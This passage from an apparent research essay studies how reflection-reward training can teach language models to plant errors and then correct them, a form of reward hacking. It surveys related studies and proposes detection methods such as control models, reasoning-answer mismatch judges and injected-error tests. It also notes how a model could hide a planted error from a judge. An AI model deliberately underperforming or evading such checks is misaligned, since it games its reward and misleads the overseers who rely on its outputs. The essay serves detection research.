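Suppose developers discard a chatbot's worst responses, fine-tune the model on the rest, and have it write the conversations for the next round. Suppose also that their judge scores a correction above an answer that needed none. If the model tends to make small mistakes and correct any mistake in the conversation, its responses might score slightly worse at first. But the conversations it writes for the next round would be full of mistakes to correct, and its responses might then score better.

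The post describes a hypothetical model with four equally common habits. One is helpful, one plants mistakes and then corrects them, and two are harmful. If developers keep all the helpful responses, three quarters of the mistake-planting ones and a quarter of the harmful ones, the mistake-planting habit grows from 25% of responses to 33%. The helpful habit grows to 44%, so the mistake-planting habit can overtake it only by scoring better in later rounds.

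That is the weakest step, because any response that corrects a planted mistake benefits from it. Responses that follow the helpful habit would also correct most of these mistakes, without losing score by planting them. Suppose a third of the new conversations contain a planted mistake and a correction adds 0.25 to the score. If the mistake-planting habit leads to every mistake being corrected and the helpful habit to four fifths, the mistake-planting habit gains only about 0.017 more per response from corrections. If planting new mistakes lowers the score by more than that on average, the helpful habit still scores higher.

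*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a simpler version of this problem. Its agents played a game in which defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a full point at the next step. Agents trained only on immediate reward learned to defect, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained a population of agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for a later gain, even though each agent's own training still ignored the future.

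The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the agents between copies of the game, so that a different agent received the later gain. Cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population, and moving the agents did not work in a simulation of news recommendation. The agents were very simple and were not language models, but the result supports the same objection, because in a shared pool of conversations one habit can also benefit from deliberate mistakes produced by another.

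The argument is stronger if each model in a population continues its own conversations, because it then keeps the benefit of its own mistakes. The post also discusses this case, but says AI companies don't train language models this way because it costs too much.

Developers often choose among saved versions of a model, which is a much weaker form of selection. As with SCoRe, choosing by a reward that includes the correction bonus could favour deliberate errors, even if every update masked the first attempt. Choosing by first-attempt and final accuracy would avoid this.

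## Telling manufactured errors from real ones

A developer who has rewarded a model for reflection needs to check whether it now makes errors in order to fix them. The wrong answer alone is rarely enough to tell, so the developer has to compare the model with others and examine the rest of the trace.

### Checks on a finished model

Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models in their own codebase make first answers worse in order to correct them, so they ran three checks on the models they trained with Self-Disagreement.

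They began by comparing the models' first-answer accuracy at the same training step, because accuracy changes during training. It did not fall in any version that included the exchange of arguments. They call this a control rather than a result because accuracy rose in every version, even one that ran the exchange but rewarded only the first answer.

The final answer repeated the challenger's at a rate of 0.693 when only the first answer earned reward, and between 0.393 and 0.419 in the versions that rewarded a correct ruling on the challenge. In a version with no ruling the rate was 0.705, so the drop seems to come from the reward for ruling correctly. The models were therefore not gaining by adopting whatever the challenger proposed. But this check would miss most manufactured errors, because a model can work out the right answer, state a wrong one and then restore the right one without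 copying the challenger.

The last check was for unreadable answers, which were rare except among SCoRe's first answers on Gemma. Their rarity elsewhere rules out one easily produced kind of error, but the check would not detect a wrong option letter in a correctly formatted answer box.

Abbasloo and Cheng describe the three checks as one-sided because a model that rejects every challenge, including the correct ones, passes them all. They therefore penalize stubbornness in the reward and measure it separately.

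### Why rising accuracy is not enough

Training can raise first-answer accuracy while also adding manufactured errors, as long as the model gains more right answers than it gives up. A developer therefore needs a control model for comparison. SCoRe, for example, raised Gemma's first-answer accuracy by about 4 points less than other methods did, and this shortfall was visible only when the methods were compared.

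The control should start from the same model, train on the same questions for the same number of steps, and leave out only the reflection reward. Abbasloo and Cheng come close with a model trained only for accuracy, although it also leaves out the second answer. Self-Disagreement finished at 36.9% on Gemma, against 37.0% for the accuracy-only model, and at 55.6% on Qwen, against 54.1%. With three training runs of each, the Gemma difference is uncertain by about a percentage point, so the comparison suggests that frequent manufactured errors are unlikely but could not detect one in every 200 questions.

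Even a good control can miss some manufactured errors. Practice at reflection sometimes improves a model's serious first attempts, as it did on the Countdown arithmetic task, and that improvement could offset the manufactured errors in the average first-attempt score.

### Errors on problems the model has mastered

A model risks least by manufacturing an error on a problem it can already solve, so a developer should look for manufactured errors there first. Abbasloo and Cheng sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model, and those answers would identify such problems. If all 32 answers to a question are right, the model's error rate on it is probably below 9%. Sampling again over several hundred such questions would give a precise average error rate.

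Suppose the trained model's first answers to these questions are now wrong much more often, while its final answers are still right. The model can still solve the questions, since general damage from training would have made both answers worse. But it isn't necessarily planting errors, because a model that has learned to save its effort for the second attempt would produce the same pattern. This probably explains the rough first queries in the database experiment.

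The choice of training questions also limits what Self-Disagreement's clean results can show. Abbasloo and Cheng left out the easier questions, so their models had few chances to learn that errors on such questions are safe. A training set full of easy questions would be a stricter test.

### Reasoning that reaches one answer and states another

The clearest sign of a manufactured error within a trace is a sound derivation followed by a different answer, as in the geometry problem where the model derived B and boxed D. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a way to count mismatches between reasoning and answer. A judge model extracts the conclusion the reasoning supports, then the stated answer, replacing an option letter with the option's content where possible. It compares the two, ignoring trivial differences such as a missing unit, and abstains if the model being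 judged gave no valid answer.

Their results are also a warning, because mismatches became common without any reflection reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and an outcome reward, on the same collection of questions as Ding and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54% during training, while mismatches rose from 6% of responses at step 60 to 19% at step 140. In one mismatch, the reasoning ended with −11, but the answer box contained the correct answer, 10. Correct answers with mismatched reasoning were more common in a 3-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but the rate rose during training in both.

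Right answers accounted for only about 6 of those 19 points. The other 13 came from wrong answers that the model's reasoning did not support. Manufactured errors would fall in this group, but most of the group may not be manufactured, since the reasoning may have pointed to a different wrong answer or to none. A developer looking for manufactured errors should count only the traces in which the reasoning reaches the right answer and the model states a wrong one, then compare that count with the control's.

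Published measures are often broader than this. *CORA* (2026) labels a trace inconsistent if the reasoning contradicts the answer or merely fails to support it. *CLARity* (2025) has a narrower category, the "dissociated answer", for cases where the model settles on one option in its reasoning and then outputs an unrelated one. This is close to what happened in the geometry problem.

On multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer that contradicts the model's reasoning may have an innocent explanation. According to *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), training on outcomes alone can teach a model to favour certain options or words, whatever its reasoning concludes. But a general preference for the letter D should affect both first and final answers, while a manufactured error appears only in the first. Manufactured errors are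 easier to identify on problems with open answers. When Wang and colleagues tested models on mathematics, reasoning and answers rarely disagreed, so a correct derivation followed by a wrong number would stand out.

A model can hide a manufactured error by making it a few lines earlier, so that the reasoning and the answer agree and the judge finds no mismatch. A measure of the model's internal state might then help. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) analysed about 168,000 steps in which the written reasoning did not match a measure of the model's commitment to an answer. In the largest group, the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing steps that hardly affected it. If a similar measure showed that a model had settled on 77 just before it wrote 75, that would be better evidence of a manufactured error than the text. But causal tests of reflection steps have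 shown that ordinary models also often write steps they do not use, so here too a comparison with a control is more informative than any single trace.

### Corrections without a diagnosis

People who correct a real mistake can usually point to it, as Ding and colleagues' released model did in the chart question. The model that boxed D in the geometry problem didn't point to one, which might suggest that its error was planted.

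A correction that doesn't diagnose the error is weak evidence that the error was manufactured, because training can teach a model to leave the diagnosis out. Ding and colleagues used a larger model to write the second responses in their fine-tuning examples, and told it to correct wrong answers "implicitly" and not to mention them. Their prompt for the finished model also asks for new reasoning "from scratch". A model trained on such examples might leave out the diagnosis even when the mistake was real.

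Models can also recover from an error without showing how. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when an error was inserted into a model's reasoning, the model often gave the right final answer even though the reasoning it wrote after the error remained corrupted.

A model that has planted an error is well placed to explain it, so a fluent diagnosis does not show that the error was genuine. If a judge rewards diagnoses, training will favour planted errors that come with a diagnosis.

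### Testing repair with injected errors

A very high fix rate is another reason for suspicion, since models are poor at fixing most of their real errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from 23.0% of the failures it detected on a set of visual puzzles. If a fifth of a model's wrong first answers are manufactured, and it fixes all of those and 23% of the rest, its overall fix rate is about 38%. But genuine improvement can also raise the rate, as SCoRe's results on programming problems suggest.

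To separate the two explanations, a developer needs errors that the model did not plant. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own response and let the model continue. The gap between the two is the *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

Fourteen models without reasoning training could correct an error when it came from the user but mostly did not when it appeared in their own response. This blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error shrank it by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On a set of school mathematics problems, one 70-billion-parameter model ended on the right answer 88.9% of the time when the error was the user's and 91.6% when it was its own.

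The position of an injected error can therefore matter as much as the model's skill, and a fair test should try both positions. The kind of error matters even more. Tsui also collected natural errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The figures are low partly because the models had already missed these errors once, but they show that success with injected errors can greatly overstate success with real ones. A model that can fix only easy slips could do well on an injected-error test and still be manufacturing errors.

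In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap after training models to correct injected errors. They fine-tuned small models on worked multiplication and Sudoku problems. A fifth of these contained injected errors, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then tested the models on new injected errors and on natural errors made by copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

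| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | noticed | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | corrected | 99% | 40% |

The inserted multiplication errors were reasonably realistic. In 10,000 tries, the program that made them reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. But the models had learned to handle errors placed at random rather than errors that arise where a model is likely to go wrong. When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time.

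A model that manufactures errors should show the same kind of gap, repairing its own errors almost every time and other models' errors much less often. But a model that has practised on its own real mistakes might show it too. To tell the two apart, a developer could have the control model do the repairs. If the control repairs the reflection-trained model's errors much more often than its own on the same problems, those errors have become easier to repair, because the reflection-trained model's skill at repair plays no part in this test. The developer should also record how often the control solves each problem when it isn't given an error to repair. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses this baseline for injected thoughts.

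Errors written on request would be convenient for training a detector, but Wu and colleagues had trouble getting usable, realistic ones by prompting language models. The mistakes were often labeled as mistakes in the output or looked implausible. The wrong letter in the geometry problem had no such label, so a detector trained on prompted errors could easily miss errors that training had produced.

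### A proposed comparison with and without a second attempt

A more direct test would change only what the model expects to happen next. This is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it. The developer gives the model each problem twice, once saying that its first answer is final and once saying that it will have a chance to revise. A model that makes errors in order to fix them has a reason to do so only in the second case. The control model answers the same problems under both instructions, because the wording alone may affect how carefully a model works. With invented figures, the first answers might look like this:

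| Model | Told the answer is final | Told it can revise |
|---|---|---|
| trained with the reflection reward | 70% | 62% |
| control | 68% | 67% |

Promising a second attempt lowers the first model's score by 8 points and the control's by 1, which leaves a difference of 7 points to explain. If about a tenth of answers change between right and wrong by chance, the standard error of that difference is roughly one point with 2,000 problems.

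A large difference could mean that the model worked out the right answer and withheld it, or that it tries less hard when it expects another chance. Counting the correct derivations that end in wrong answers under each instruction would help tell these apart.

A difference of zero would not rule out manufactured errors either. Self-Disagreement first prompts the model for step-by-step reasoning and an answer, without mentioning the later challenge. A model trained this way always gets a second turn without being told to expect one, so any habit of answering wrongly first could persist even if a developer adds an instruction that the first answer is final. The test suits Ding and colleagues' setup better, because their prompt describes the optional second response and a developer can delete that description.

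### Using a detector as a penalty

A developer who has a detector can add it to the reward. Jia and colleagues had a judge rank the traces that reached the right answer to a question. Each trace earned a point for every trace ranked below it and half a point for every tie, and the total was divided by the number of other traces in the ranking. Subtracting the group's average gave a bonus between −0.5 and +0.5. The bonus raised accuracy from 53.6% to 55.9%. When only right answers whose reasoning matched were counted, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 54.7%.

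The same ranking could remove the incentive to manufacture errors. In the earlier group of four traces, one makes an error and corrects it for a reward of 1.0, while the other three are right the first time and receive 0.75 each. If the judge ranks the corrected trace last and the others equal, its reward falls to 0.50 and theirs rise to 0.92, which changes its advantage from +1.73 to −1.73. A trace with a real error would be penalized just as much if the judge ranked it last.

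*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a detector that takes fewer resources to run, a model that scores how well the reasoning supports the decision to answer or refuse. The researchers added it after seeing responses that identified enough evidence for an answer but then concluded that there was none. If applied to first attempts, such a score would penalize a correct derivation followed by the wrong answer letter, but not a real mistake that followed from the reasoning.

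False alarms matter more when manufactured errors are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 repaired errors are manufactured, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 16 manufactured errors and 49 honest ones. About three quarters of the penalties would then fall on the self-correction that the developer wanted to encourage. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalizing what a monitor detects can distort a model's behaviour in other ways.
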